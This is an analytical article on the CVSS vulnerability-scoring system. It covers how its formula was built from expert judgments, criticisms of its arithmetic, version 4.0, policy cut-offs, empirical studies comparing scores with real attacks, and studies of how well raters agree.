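The weights came from expert judgments of severity, not from data on attacks. Manion describes the method as having experts rank severity and then "create math to fit". *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST report by Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), explains how this worked in 2014 and 2015. The special interest group that maintains CVSS wrote vectors for a set of real vulnerabilities and sorted them into five severity levels. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would give each vector a score in the range for its level. The group tested the equation on other vectors but did not publish the data that outsiders would need to repeat the work.

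The mathematicians found no equation that fitted every case, so the maintainers accepted errors of up to 0.5 points beyond the edge of the intended band. FIRST says that a vector the experts expected to be High could score from 6.6 to 9.3. A flaw can therefore be placed in the wrong band even if every rater chooses the same vector.

The formula for the Environmental score had another fault. In version 3.0, changing the loss of confidentiality from Low to High could lower the score. In one of FIRST's examples, it fell from 5.6 to 5.5. This happened because the term with the 15th power could grow faster than the rest of the formula when damage was near the maximum. Version 3.1 replaced the 15 with a 13 in the Environmental formula and added a new constant, 0.9731, which FIRST chose because it removed the fault while changing as few other scores as possible. The error was small, but this kind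 of mistake is hard to notice in a formula whose terms have no independent meaning.

### Arithmetic on ordered categories

Jonathan Spring, Manion and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon made the fullest case against the formula, in the white paper *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and the article *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). They argued that the formula's maintainers had offered neither evidence nor theory to show why the answers should have numerical weights at all, or why this equation should combine them. Manion also called for a replacement in a TechTarget interview, *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

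The answers to a CVSS metric are ordered categories. Raters know that an attack over the internet is worse than one from the same local network, which is worse than one that requires access to the machine itself. But the formula needs a number for each category, and the order alone does not determine how far apart those numbers should be. The maintainers had to choose the gaps, and their choice can change which flaws rank highest.

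Consider three flaws that give an attacker complete control, with low complexity and unchanged scope:

- An attacker on the same local network can exploit the first without an account or a victim's help.
- An attacker on the internet can exploit the second with an ordinary account.
- An attacker on the internet can exploit the third if a victim clicks something.

All three flaws score 8.8 because Adjacent, Low privileges and Required interaction happen to have the same weight, 0.62. If the weight for Adjacent were 0.70, the first flaw would score 9.1 and become Critical. If it were 0.58, the flaw would score 8.6 and rank last. Both weights lie between those for Local (0.55) and Network (0.85), as the definitions require, and nothing in the definitions favours any one of these rankings.

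The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described a related problem in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that combines categories for likelihood and damage into an overall rating. Suppose a team measures both on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls values below 0.5 Low and values above it High. Two Lows make a Low risk, one High and one Low make a Medium, and two Highs make a High.

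| Threat | Likelihood | Damage | Rating in the matrix | Likelihood × damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 (Low) | 0.35 (Low) | Low | 0.140 |
| B | 0.65 (High) | 0.10 (Low) | Medium | 0.065 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected damage is more than twice as large. If every threat's likelihood and damage add up to 0.75, as they do here, every threat rated Low has an expected damage above 0.125 and every threat rated Medium has one below it. A team that followed the matrix would then do worse than one that chose at random. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" in this way when more likely threats tend to do less damage.

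His result does not transfer directly to CVSS, because it checks the ranking against a true quantity, expected damage, and CVSS severity has no equivalent. CVSS also uses more categories than a small matrix. But like a matrix, CVSS discards the differences within each category and then combines the categories as if the distances between them were known. If the weights are badly chosen, the ranking will be wrong even when every rater answers correctly.

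The decimal point also makes the scores look more precise than they are. The eight metrics allow 2,592 vectors, but there are only 101 scores from 0.0 to 10.0. The lowest score above zero is 1.6, so the 2,496 vectors with some impact share at most 85 scores, an average of at least 29 vectors per score. Real flaws also cluster on a few vectors, which makes ties more frequent.

### The maintainers' reply

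Spring also co-wrote the 2022 NIST report, which answered many of these criticisms. Mell and colleagues agreed that "such math is invalid in most cases" and that the formula had been developed opaquely. But they argued that this is acceptable if people use scores only to rank flaws. The formula is then an "opaque box", judged by whether it produces the order that experts want.

To test this, they selected the 66 vectors that covered 90% of the flaws scored with version 3.1 in the NVD. Twelve members of the CVSS group, including Spring, compared pairs of vectors and judged whether they were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe. The researchers asked them to use their own opinions and ignore existing scores. The task took 3.5 hours on average. A voting procedure then merged the 12 rankings into one with 16 levels.

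The researchers then looked for the scores closest to the CVSS scores that followed this merged ranking. The two differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. For 65 of the 66 vectors, both scores fell in the same severity band. This is good evidence that the formula orders common types of flaw roughly as its maintainers would.

It is weaker evidence about the numbers themselves. The researchers derived the comparison scores from the CVSS scores, changing them only as much as the experts' ranking required, so the small differences between the two sets cannot show that 9.0 is the right distance above 7.0. The 12 experts also did not assign severity bands, so the match on 65 vectors does not mean they would have called the same flaws Critical. The researchers did not test the other 2,430 vectors with some impact.

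The experts also disagreed more than the merged ranking shows. On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of vector pairs and ranked the vectors in opposite order for 14.4%. One expert who repeated the exercise contradicted their own first ranking on 27.9% of pairs. Voting removes much of this noise, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares. All 12 experts helped maintain CVSS, and the study did not compare their opinions with what attackers later did.

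### Version 4.0

Version 4.0 abandoned the formula. It also removed Scope. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, raters now judge the damage to the vulnerable system separately from the damage to other systems, one of several changes to the metrics. FIRST built the new scores in six steps:

1. It sorted about 15 million possible vectors, including those with threat and environmental metrics, into 270 groups of similar severity.
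2. Experts compared vectors that represented the groups.
3. FIRST used these comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe.
4. Experts decided where in the ranking each severity band should begin, keeping the bands compatible with version 3.
5. FIRST spread the groups in each band over the scores available, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High.
6. It added a small adjustment so that vectors within a group could have different scores.

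A calculator now looks up a vector's group in a published table and applies the adjustment, without the unexplained weights and 15th powers used before. This answers part of Spring and colleagues' objection. Experts can say which of two flaws is worse without knowing by how much, so it is reasonable to build a ranking from their judgments.

The local and network versions of the Acrobat flaw now belong to the same group, so their scores differ by about 0.2 points instead of the full point in version 3.1. Disagreements matter more when the two ratings fall in different groups. A flaw that gives complete control of the vulnerable system, without an account or a victim's help, scores 9.3 if the attacker can be anywhere on the internet and 8.7 if the attacker must be on the local network. Choosing the wrong option therefore still moves the flaw between Critical and High.

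The scoring also still does some arithmetic on ordered categories. The adjustment within a group treats the steps between answers as equal, so moving from Network to Adjacent counts the same as moving from needing no account to needing an ordinary one. FIRST meant this adjustment to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, which limits the harm. The distances between groups have no firmer basis, since they depend on how many groups share each band. So a score of 8.0 still does not mean twice the severity of 4.0, and averaging the scores of a network's flaws is still hard to justify.

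Version 4.0 also keeps the same 101 possible scores, although its new base metrics allow 104,976 vectors. More fundamentally, the ranking rests on expert opinion, as it did in version 3. Version 4.0 makes that opinion easier to inspect and removes a questionable equation, but improving the mathematics cannot establish whether the experts were right about which flaws matter.

### Scores that became rules

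According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a vendor's Base Score describes a reasonable worst case on a system with no mitigations, and users should then refine it. If they do not, the other metrics keep their default values, which assume the highest severity, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification. Rules tend to use the unrefined score because it is public and the same for everyone.

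The payment-card industry adopted such a rule early. According to FIRST's 2019 guide, the industry's Data Security Standard incorporated CVSS version 2.0 in September 2007, and merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. The rule is now narrower. Under version 4.0.1 of the standard, published in 2024, an approved company scans a merchant's internet-facing systems every three months, and a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher normally fails the scan. Regardless of score, SQL injection fails the scan and a flaw that can only cause a denial of service does not. For flaws inside the network, merchants use their own risk rankings.

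All four Acrobat scores are far above 4.0, so the argument over its vector would not change the outcome under a rule with that cut-off, but other judgments would. In version 3.1, a flaw that leaks a little information to anyone on the internet scores 5.3 if its attack complexity is rated low, meaning the attack always works, and 3.7 if it is rated high, meaning the attack depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. A merchant with the flaw would fail the scan with the first rating and pass with the second.

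The US government tied deadlines to severity bands. In April 2019, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 19-02 gave federal civilian agencies 15 days to fix Critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix High ones. Under similar deadlines, a team would have 30 days to fix the Acrobat flaw if it scored 7.8, 8.6 or 8.8, but 15 days if it scored 9.6. In 2021 CISA added separate deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalog, whatever their scores. Under its June 2026 directive, severity is only one of four factors that determine how soon agencies must act.

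## CVSS scores tested against real attacks, from 2012

The CVSS formula is based on expert opinion, so checking whether high scores go to the flaws attackers use requires records of attacks. In 2010, Bozorgi and colleagues found that the exploitability part of the score did not correlate well with the existence of published exploit code. This meant that either the score or the existence of published code was a poor guide to attacks.

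In *A Preliminary Analysis of Vulnerability Scores for Attacks in Wild* (2012), Allodi and Massacci compared CVSS scores with attacks detected by the security company Symantec. They knew of no earlier study that had done this on any scale. They expanded the work in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013) and published a journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014).

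### Four lists of flaws

The 2013 paper uses four lists:

| List | What it contains | Flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVD | Every publicly catalogued flaw | 49,599 |
| Exploit-DB | Flaws for which someone has published proof-of-concept code | 8,122 |
| Symantec | Flaws used in attacks that Symantec's products detected | 1,277 |
| Exploit kits | Flaws targeted by tools on sale to criminals | 114 |

An exploit kit is a website an attacker sets up to check each visitor's computer for known flaws and install malware through any it finds. Allodi and Massacci collected the contents of more than 90 kits, partly from criminal forums they declined to name.

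Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of the flaws in the exploit kits, 4% of those that had published code but were in no kit, and 2% of those that had no published code and were in no kit. Exploit-DB also lacked code for about two-thirds of the flaws that Symantec had seen attackers use. Allodi and Massacci suspected that many people posted code there to show off their skills. Published code was therefore a poor guide to attacks, but that did not show that CVSS scores were reliable.

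### What a cut-off catches

The researchers called scores of 9 and above High, scores from 6 up to 9 Medium and anything lower Low. They then combined High and Medium, so the rule they tested amounts to "fix everything that scores 6 or more". Their published counts give this table:

| | Symantec saw attacks | Symantec saw none | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 6 or more | 1,005 | 26,879 | 27,884 |
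| Score below 6 | 272 | 21,443 | 21,715 |
| Total | 1,277 | 48,322 | 49,599 |

The rule covers 79% of the attacked flaws (1,005 of 1,277). But its precision is only 3.6%, so a team would fix about 28 flaws for each one that attackers used. Choosing flaws at random would give a precision of 2.6%.

The rule's precision is low partly because the rule is not selective. It correctly leaves alone only 44% of the flaws that Symantec never saw attacked, a share called its specificity. The other reason is that attacks are rare. If attackers used half of all flaws, a rule with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of 59%. At the real rate, even a rule that left alone 90% of the unattacked flaws would have a precision of only 17%.

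Raising the cut-off to 9 leaves 7,026 flaws. Symantec had seen attacks on 612 of them, or 8.7%, more than three times the average rate. But a team that fixed only flaws scoring 9 or more would miss 665 of the attacked flaws, over half of them.

### The case-control study

These raw counts may be misleading, because the flaws that Symantec saw attackers use differ from other flaws in many ways besides their scores. Medical researchers faced a similar problem in the 1950s when they linked smoking to lung cancer. They took patients who had the disease (cases) and similar people who did not (controls), and compared how many in each group had smoked. Allodi and Massacci adapted this method, with an attack in place of the cancer and a high score in place of smoking.

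The cases were the flaws on Symantec's list. The researchers drew random samples from each of the other lists, matched to the cases on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They repeated this 400 times and took the median results. These samples, unlike the controls in a hospital study, could include flaws that had been attacked, and the researchers counted how many did. They defined "risk reduction" as the share of flaws scoring 6 or more that had been attacked, minus the same share for flaws scoring less than 6.

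| Sample drawn from | Attacked, score 6 or more | Attacked, score below 6 | Risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVD | 48 of 960 (5.0%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) | 3.5 points |
| Exploit-DB | 104 of 878 (11.8%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) | 10.5 points |
| Exploit kits | 76 of 93 (81.7%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) | 61.7 points |

Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing flaws just because they have high CVSS scores reduces risk negligibly. Fixing flaws with published exploit code reduces it somewhat more, and fixing those included in exploit kits reduces it far more. For comparison, they cited an estimate that seat belts reduce deaths by 43%.

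The comparison with seat belts understates how well CVSS performs, because the seat-belt figure is a proportion of the deaths that would otherwise occur, while the figures in the table are differences in percentage points. Measured as a proportion, the rate of attack in the NVD sample was 72% lower for flaws that scored below 6 than for the rest. High and Medium flaws were about four times as likely to be attacked as Low ones in both the NVD and the kits, although only ten of the kit flaws scored Low. The risk reduction is 17 times larger for the kits than for the NVD mainly because attackers use most of the flaws in the kits. A team therefore learns much more from learning that a flaw is in a kit than from its score.

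However, kits contain too few flaws to replace a general rule. About 78 of the kit flaws were on Symantec's list, only 6% of the flaws that Symantec had seen attackers use. A team that fixed only the kit flaws would have excellent precision but very poor recall.

The journal version of the study is known for the harsher conclusion that fixing flaws by CVSS score can be no better than choosing them at random. The strength of the evidence for this depends on how the flaws being compared are matched. After questions from the audience at Black Hat, a security conference, the researchers added results for 80 combinations of controls in an appendix to the 2013 paper. When they considered only software that appears on Symantec's list, the risk reduction from the score alone rose from 3.5 points to 8.5. When they matched flaws on the exact software and kept only those from 2009 to 2012, it fell to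 about −20, meaning that attackers were more likely to use the low-scoring flaws. The researchers doubted that exact matching made sense, because a flaw in WebKit, for example, also affects the browsers built on it.

Every combination that produced an estimate gave a positive result for both Exploit-DB and the exploit kits, ranging from about 11 to 42 points for Exploit-DB and about 20 to 80 points for the kits. The evidence that exploit code matters is therefore much more robust than any particular figure for the CVSS score.

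### Why attackers ignore most severe flaws

The link was weak partly because the exploitability subscore, which is meant to measure ease of attack, hardly varied. In version 2 of CVSS, which the study used, almost every flaw had a subscore between 8 and 10. About 87% of flaws could be attacked over a network and 95% required no login, so these two factors could do little to separate the flaws that attackers chose from the rest.

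Attackers also weigh effort against reward in a way the formula does not reflect. Flaws of medium complexity and high impact made up 32.5% of Symantec's list but only 7.7% of the NVD. Flaws of medium complexity and low impact made up 2.4% of Symantec's list and 14.8% of the NVD. Attackers used easily exploited flaws whether their impact was high or low.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this into a theory of criminals who attack large numbers of machines. Building a reliable exploit is expensive, while reusing one costs little. An attacker who already has a working exploit will therefore put off building another as long as

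C / R > δ / (λ + δ) × Δθ

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, and R is the most it could earn if every target were vulnerable. Δθ is the extra share of targets the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which targets install patches, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income.

Suppose the exploit would cost 5% of the maximum revenue, and λ and δ are equal, so the fraction is one half. If the exploit would reach an extra 4% of targets, the right-hand side is 2% and the attacker waits. If it would reach an extra 20%, the right-hand side is 10% and the attacker builds it now. If the new flaw is in the same version of the same program as the old one, it adds no targets, so Δθ is zero and the attacker should wait unless the exploit is free.

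This could explain why so many severe flaws go unused. If one version of a browser has ten flaws that each give an attacker complete control in the same way, CVSS gives all ten the same high score, which is reasonable for a measure of severity. But criminals need only one of them, and no formula based on the same metrics as CVSS could identify which. Criminals can also make more money from a popular program for the same work, and the Base Score doesn't measure popularity.

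The researchers tested the theory on up to three years of Symantec's records from more than a million machines. They looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines and found that repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for every type of software. About 800 days passed before half the machines faced attacks on a new flaw. An earlier version of the paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), found that the great majority of attacks on each software version exploited a single flaw.

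Internet Explorer seemed to be an exception, with many attacks on two different flaws in version 7. The exploits for the two flaws were nearly the same code with different variable names, so the second took almost no work to build. This fits the theory, although the researchers found the explanation only after seeing the anomaly. The theory also leaves a lot unexplained, as their fullest ordinary regression accounted for only 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. It also applies to mass attacks, not to government hackers, who may be willing to spend months on one target.

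### Attacks that nobody recorded

All these results depend on what Symantec could detect. Its list mainly covered attacks on home computers and was likely to miss attacks aimed at one company. The exploit kits mostly targeted consumer programs on Windows, the kind of software Symantec's customers ran. Some of the 76% overlap between the two lists may therefore reflect which computers Symantec monitored.

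If Symantec's data missed some attacks, the precision of a CVSS rule would look worse than it was. If Symantec saw only a quarter of the flaws that attackers used, and the rest had a similar spread of scores, the precision of the "6 or more" rule would be 14% rather than 3.6%. A team would still fix about seven flaws for each one under attack. The rule would be precise only if the unseen attacks were both very numerous and concentrated on high-scoring flaws. That could be true of targeted attacks, but it can't be determined from Symantec's data.

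The records are still incomplete. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026) describes reliable data on exploitation as scarce. CISA's KEV catalog can miss targeted attacks, as *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) points out. The security company VulnCheck keeps a longer list that includes everything in CISA's. VulnCheck's list had 4,599 entries, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). Studies that use different lists can therefore disagree about whether a flaw has been exploited.

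The researchers took their scores from a copy of the NVD and did not reconstruct what each score had been before the first attack, which could bias the result in the other direction.

### Whether patching hides the link

CVSS might also look like a poor predictor of attacks partly because companies act on its scores. If they rush to fix flaws that score 9 or 10, criminals have fewer machines to attack through those flaws and may turn to lower-scoring ones that companies have neglected.

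*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2018) argues that uneven patching cannot explain the pattern of attacks. Uneven patching should lead to more attacks on the flaws that companies are slow to fix, but it does not explain why most flaws draw several orders of magnitude fewer attacks than the most attacked ones. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (Allodi and Massacci, 2017) analysed Symantec data in which 86 of the 408 attacked flaws drew more than 100,000 attacks each, while half drew about 50 or fewer.

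Patching was also slow. The 2021 article cites a study in which fixing 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months, which leaves attackers time to exploit a severe flaw. Symantec's products also counted attempted attacks, so a machine did not stop appearing in the records as soon as its owner installed a patch.

These are good reasons to doubt that patching explains the huge gaps between flaws, but patching could still have a smaller effect on the link between scores and attacks. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how quickly companies fixed high-scoring and low-scoring flaws in the same software.

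### Later tests

Allodi and Massacci's 2017 study compared several patching rules on about 14,000 flaws, matched by year and type of software:

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 4 or more | 13,715 | 23.2 points |
| Low complexity | 7,552 | 13.0 points |
| Low or medium complexity | 13,952 | 5.2 points |
| High "attack potential" | 8,308 | 26.8 points |

The payment-card industry's cut-off of 4 does surprisingly well by this measure because it selects 95% of the flaws, so the few it leaves out are very unlikely to be attacked. It would be almost no help to a team with time to fix only a tenth of its flaws.

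The researchers calculate attack potential, their own measure, by multiplying the logarithm of a flaw's impact by a number for its ease of attack. In practice, the rule selects flaws of medium or high impact unless they are hard to exploit. It requires 39% less work than the cut-off of 4 and reduces risk slightly more, which suggests that the CVSS vector contains useful information that is lost in the score. But the researchers had noticed the pattern in Symantec's data before they tested the rule against Symantec's list, so it might work less well on other data.

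Newer studies have used CISA's catalog in place of Symantec's list. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates. Only 13 (2.2%) were in the catalog of flaws with known attacks, and 12 of those scored above 7, so a cut-off of 7 had a recall of 92%. As in the Symantec data, high recall may come with low precision.

The rates in Martinuz and Ceravolo's samples were even lower, at no more than about one flaw in 1,000. Symantec's 2.6% covers attacks over many years, so the figures are not comparable, but the lower rates are closer to what a team faces when deciding about a new flaw.

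CVSS is also limited as a ranking because many flaws share the same score. Flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the list of top-scoring flaws for 2025, and the researchers used publication dates to choose which ones to include. The list caught five of the flaws that CISA later added, but it could have caught anywhere from three to nine if the tie had been broken differently. For early 2026, the list caught four of 11, with a possible range of one to five, while a random list would have caught about half a flaw on average. The scores beat chance in both periods, but the margin depended heavily on how ties were broken.

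*FORGE* (2026) tested how far an automated system could get in exploiting 603 known flaws. The rank correlation between its progress and CVSS scores was 0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero. The flaws all came from one dataset and may have been unusually alike. The result also concerns what is technically possible, while Allodi and Massacci studied what criminals choose to do. But if automation makes exploits much less work to develop, the work-averse theory implies that criminals will replace their old ones sooner, and past exploitation rates may underestimate future ones.

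### Severity used as risk

The CVSS Base Score is defined as a measure of severity, not a forecast of attacks, so FIRST can argue that none of these results count against it. The tests also count minor and disastrous attacks equally, so they don't measure how well CVSS identifies the attacks that would do the most damage.

Even researchers commonly confuse severity with risk. Allodi and Massacci (2012) describe CVSS as based on the usual definition of risk, likelihood times impact. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* argues that all 13 exploited Microsoft flaws should have scored above 9 because attackers were using them. Under FIRST's rules, however, reported attacks are not a reason to change a Base Score.

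People who write patching rules have also used the score for decisions that depend on risk. In its guidance on automated security checks, NIST told organisations to use Base Scores "to assist in prioritizing the remediation" of flaws by relative severity, and a US government notice required agencies to use tools that followed the same protocol. According to *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026), CVSS is still the main score that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple use to report and prioritise flaws.

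Fixing flaws in order of severity is a sound way to reduce risk only if attackers are about equally likely to target all of them, or much more likely to target the severe ones. This was far from true in Allodi and Massacci's samples. Among flaws that scored 6 or more, attackers had used 82% of those in exploit kits and 5% of those in the general sample. A flaw from the general sample would have to do about 16 times as much damage as one from a kit to carry the same expected loss.

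CISA's catalog gives teams direct evidence of attacks, but only after the first ones have happened. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) stresses that an entry in such a catalog records an outcome, while a probability of exploitation is a forecast. A team needs a forecast to decide what to do about a flaw that nobody has attacked yet, and a Base Score does not provide one.

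## Whether raters agree on CVSS, 2009 to 2024

The studies of real attacks took each flaw's published score as given, although another analyst might have scored it differently. According to FIRST's specification for version 3.1, however, "vulnerability scoring is intended to be agnostic to the individual and their organization". If scores do depend on the rater, the resulting noise also weakens their link with attacks, as Spearman's formula predicts.

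Early research could not show whether raters agreed because it looked at one score per flaw. In *An Analysis of CVSS Version 2 Vulnerability Scoring*, Scarfone and Mell (2009) examined about 11,000 flaws in the NVD and found that version 2 gave a greater variety of scores than version 1. The scores could have varied because the flaws differed or because the raters did.

*An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Holm and Afridi, 2015) had more raters, 384 in all. Each assessed ten flaws from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), three that everyone saw and seven drawn at random. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the evaluations differed in severity from the NVD's.

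The NVD sorted version 2 scores into three levels, so someone guessing evenly among them would have differed from the NVD about two-thirds of the time. The 38% also includes any mistakes by the NVD. If the NVD and the participants were equally accurate and erred independently, each would have been right about 77% of the time. Holm and Afridi suggested several additions to CVSS, including one for a flaw's scope. Version 3.0 introduced a Scope metric the same year, and users later found it the hardest metric.

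### Thirty flaws in ninety minutes

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) tested 73 people in Italy: 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before. After an introductory talk, they had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from short public descriptions. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from that of the group that maintains CVSS. They left out the Scope metric because the group's members were themselves debating how to identify it.

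An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), gives the average size and the spread of the errors on each metric. The share of wrong answers follows from these:

| Metric | Untrained students | Security students | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | 37–47% | 31–40% | 29–37% |
| Attack complexity | 47% | 35% | 35% |
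| Privileges required | 55% | 51% | 51% |
| User interaction | 45% | 45% | 28% |
| Confidentiality | 58% | 39% | 38% |
| Integrity | 56% | 38% | 39% |
| Availability | 60% | 39% | 37% |

For a metric with three ordered answers, such as availability, a wrong answer is one or two steps off. The professionals' average error on availability was 0.51 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.73, so their average squared error was 0.51² + 0.73² = 0.79. Both averages fit only if about 23% of answers were one step off and 14% were two steps off (0.23 + 2 × 0.14 = 0.51 and 0.23 + 4 × 0.14 = 0.79), so about 37% were wrong. Attack vector has four answers, so the same method gives only a range for the share that were wrong.

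Random guessing would be wrong half the time on attack complexity and user interaction, which have two possible answers each, and two-thirds of the time on the metrics with three. The untrained students did barely better than chance on attack complexity. The professionals did better than chance on every metric, but still got half of the answers on privileges wrong.

Security training helped. After adjusting for differences between people and between flaws, Allodi and colleagues estimated that the professionals' odds of error (the ratio of wrong answers to right ones) were 34% to 72% of the untrained students' odds, depending on the metric. Professionals and security students did about equally well on every metric except user interaction, where professionals did better. The researchers suggest this is because professionals know from their work how phishing and similar attacks reach a victim.

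Some of the mistakes came from the wording of the descriptions. One flaw in Java let "remote attackers" gain privileges with a malicious image, and many students chose Network as the attack vector. The official answer was Local, because the software loads the image on the victim's machine. The description of another flaw listed many affected Microsoft products. Students seem to have taken the list to mean that the attack worked only in unusual configurations, and so rated its complexity too high.

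Participants' severity scores were closer to the official ones than their answers on individual metrics were. The researchers describe the severity estimates as only marginally off, because a single mistake often changes the score little and mistakes can cancel out. In their example, an attacker exploits a Windows flaw with a malicious fax cover page. The official vector scores 7.8 if scope is unchanged. A security student and a professional each got one metric wrong, and their vectors score 7.3 and 8.4, both still High. An untrained student who reported being confident in the answer got all seven metrics wrong, which gave a score of 5.0, or Medium. Across the whole experiment, confident raters were clearly more accurate only on confidentiality and integrity.

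Allodi and colleagues measured accuracy, but low accuracy usually means low agreement too. If two people are each right about attack complexity 65% of the time and err independently, they agree in 0.65² + 0.35² = 55% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected if both tossed coins. Agreement would be higher if some flaws were easy for everyone and others hard. The test conditions were also harsh, since beginners had about three minutes per flaw and only the description to work from.

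### Eight flaws and 196 users

Wunder and colleagues tested people who already used CVSS at work. They first asked three experts, and then another 18, which judgments caused arguments. Based on the answers, they chose three metrics (attack vector, user interaction and scope) and looked for common types of flaw that made these metrics hard to rate. In the winter of 2020–21, 196 CVSS users with a median of five years' experience each scored four of eight flaws. Most said that they often rated similar flaws and that the descriptions were clear.

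Two of the flaws were cases of cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" kind, the victim has to follow a specially made link. In the "stored" kind, the code sits on a page and runs for anyone who opens it. The researchers took the correct answers from FIRST's published examples of the same or similar flaws. The exact counts are in the survey's data file, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*:

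| Flaw | Metric | Users' answers | FIRST's answer | Finn's coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious PDF in Chrome | Attack vector | Network 70, Local 29 | Network | 0.33 |
| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | Attack vector | Local 59, Network 39, Physical 1 | Local | 0.21 |
| Banking app that fails to check a server's identity | Attack vector | Network 66, Adjacent 29, Local 4 | Network | 0.75 |
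| Reflected XSS | User interaction | Required 73, None 24 | Required | 0.25 |
| Stored XSS | User interaction | Required 57, None 40 | Required | 0.02 |
| Reflected XSS | Scope | Unchanged 59, Changed 38 | Changed | 0.04 |
| Stored XSS | Scope | Unchanged 59, Changed 38 | Changed | 0.04 |
| SQL injection | Scope | Unchanged 63, Changed 34 | Unchanged | 0.08 |
| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | Scope | Unchanged 60, Changed 39 | Unchanged | 0.04 |
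| Malicious PDF in Chrome | Scope | Unchanged 62, Changed 37 | Unchanged | 0.05 |

Overall, 60% of these answers matched FIRST's.

The two PDF flaws are nearly the same attack, but FIRST rates the Chrome flaw Network and the Acrobat flaw Local, for reasons that also decide the Acrobat flaw's score. Users chose Network 71% of the time for Chrome and 39% for Acrobat. On scope, their answers had little relation to FIRST's. They chose Changed 39% of the time for the two flaws FIRST rates Changed, and 37% of the time for the three it rates Unchanged. Such answers add almost nothing but noise to a score. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The answers were not quite that random on other flaws, as only 14% chose Changed for a server that reveals its software version.

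### Finn's coefficient

Cohen's kappa is no use for measuring how far many people agree about a single flaw. It takes its estimate of chance agreement from the raters' own answers, and with only one flaw the result is always about zero. Wunder and colleagues used a coefficient that R. H. Finn published in 1970. The researcher numbers the possible answers from 1 to k in order and calculates the variance of the answers that people gave, s². The coefficient compares this with the variance that would result if people chose every answer equally often:

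Finn's coefficient = 1 − s² / ((k² − 1) / 12)

A value of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means that the answers varied as much as random ones.

Attack vector has four possible answers: Network (1), Adjacent (2), Local (3) and Physical (4). Random answers would have a variance of (16 − 1) / 12 = 1.25. For the Chrome flaw, about 70% of users chose 1 and 30% chose 3, so the mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84. The coefficient is 1 − 0.84 / 1.25 = 0.33, which the researchers class as "poor" agreement.

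Scope has two answers, so the random variance is (4 − 1) / 12 = 0.25. A 60/40 split has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 0.24 / 0.25 = 0.04. With this split, two users chosen at random give the same answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone answered by coin flip. But the coefficient is also a strict measure, since even an 80/20 split on a two-answer metric gives only 0.36, which is still "poor".

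The coefficient also depends on the distance between answers, so the 0.75 for the banking app overstates how well users agreed. Most dissenters on the banking app chose Adjacent, one step from Network, while those on Chrome chose Local, two steps away. Two users picked at random were less likely to give the same answer for the banking app (53%) than for Chrome (58%). In the CVSS formula, moving from Network to Adjacent lowers the weight from 0.85 to 0.62, which is 77% of the drop from Network to Local, so the disagreement about the banking app affected the score nearly as much as the one about Chrome.

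### From single metrics to severity levels

Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that they expected to cause trouble, so their coefficients don't describe CVSS as a whole. Their data file also covers the other metrics. Across all 64 combinations of flaw and metric, an average of 73% of users chose the most popular answer. That share ranged from 98%, for the privileges an attacker needs to see a server's software version, to 46%, for the effect of stored XSS on availability. Some of the worst disagreements were on metrics the researchers had set aside because the answer depends more on context. For the Acrobat flaw, 51 users rated attack complexity Low and 48 rated it High.

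Teams usually act on the severity level, which combines all eight answers:

| Flaw | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Chance that two users match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflected XSS | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| Stored XSS | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| SQL injection | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Server reveals its software version | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
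| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
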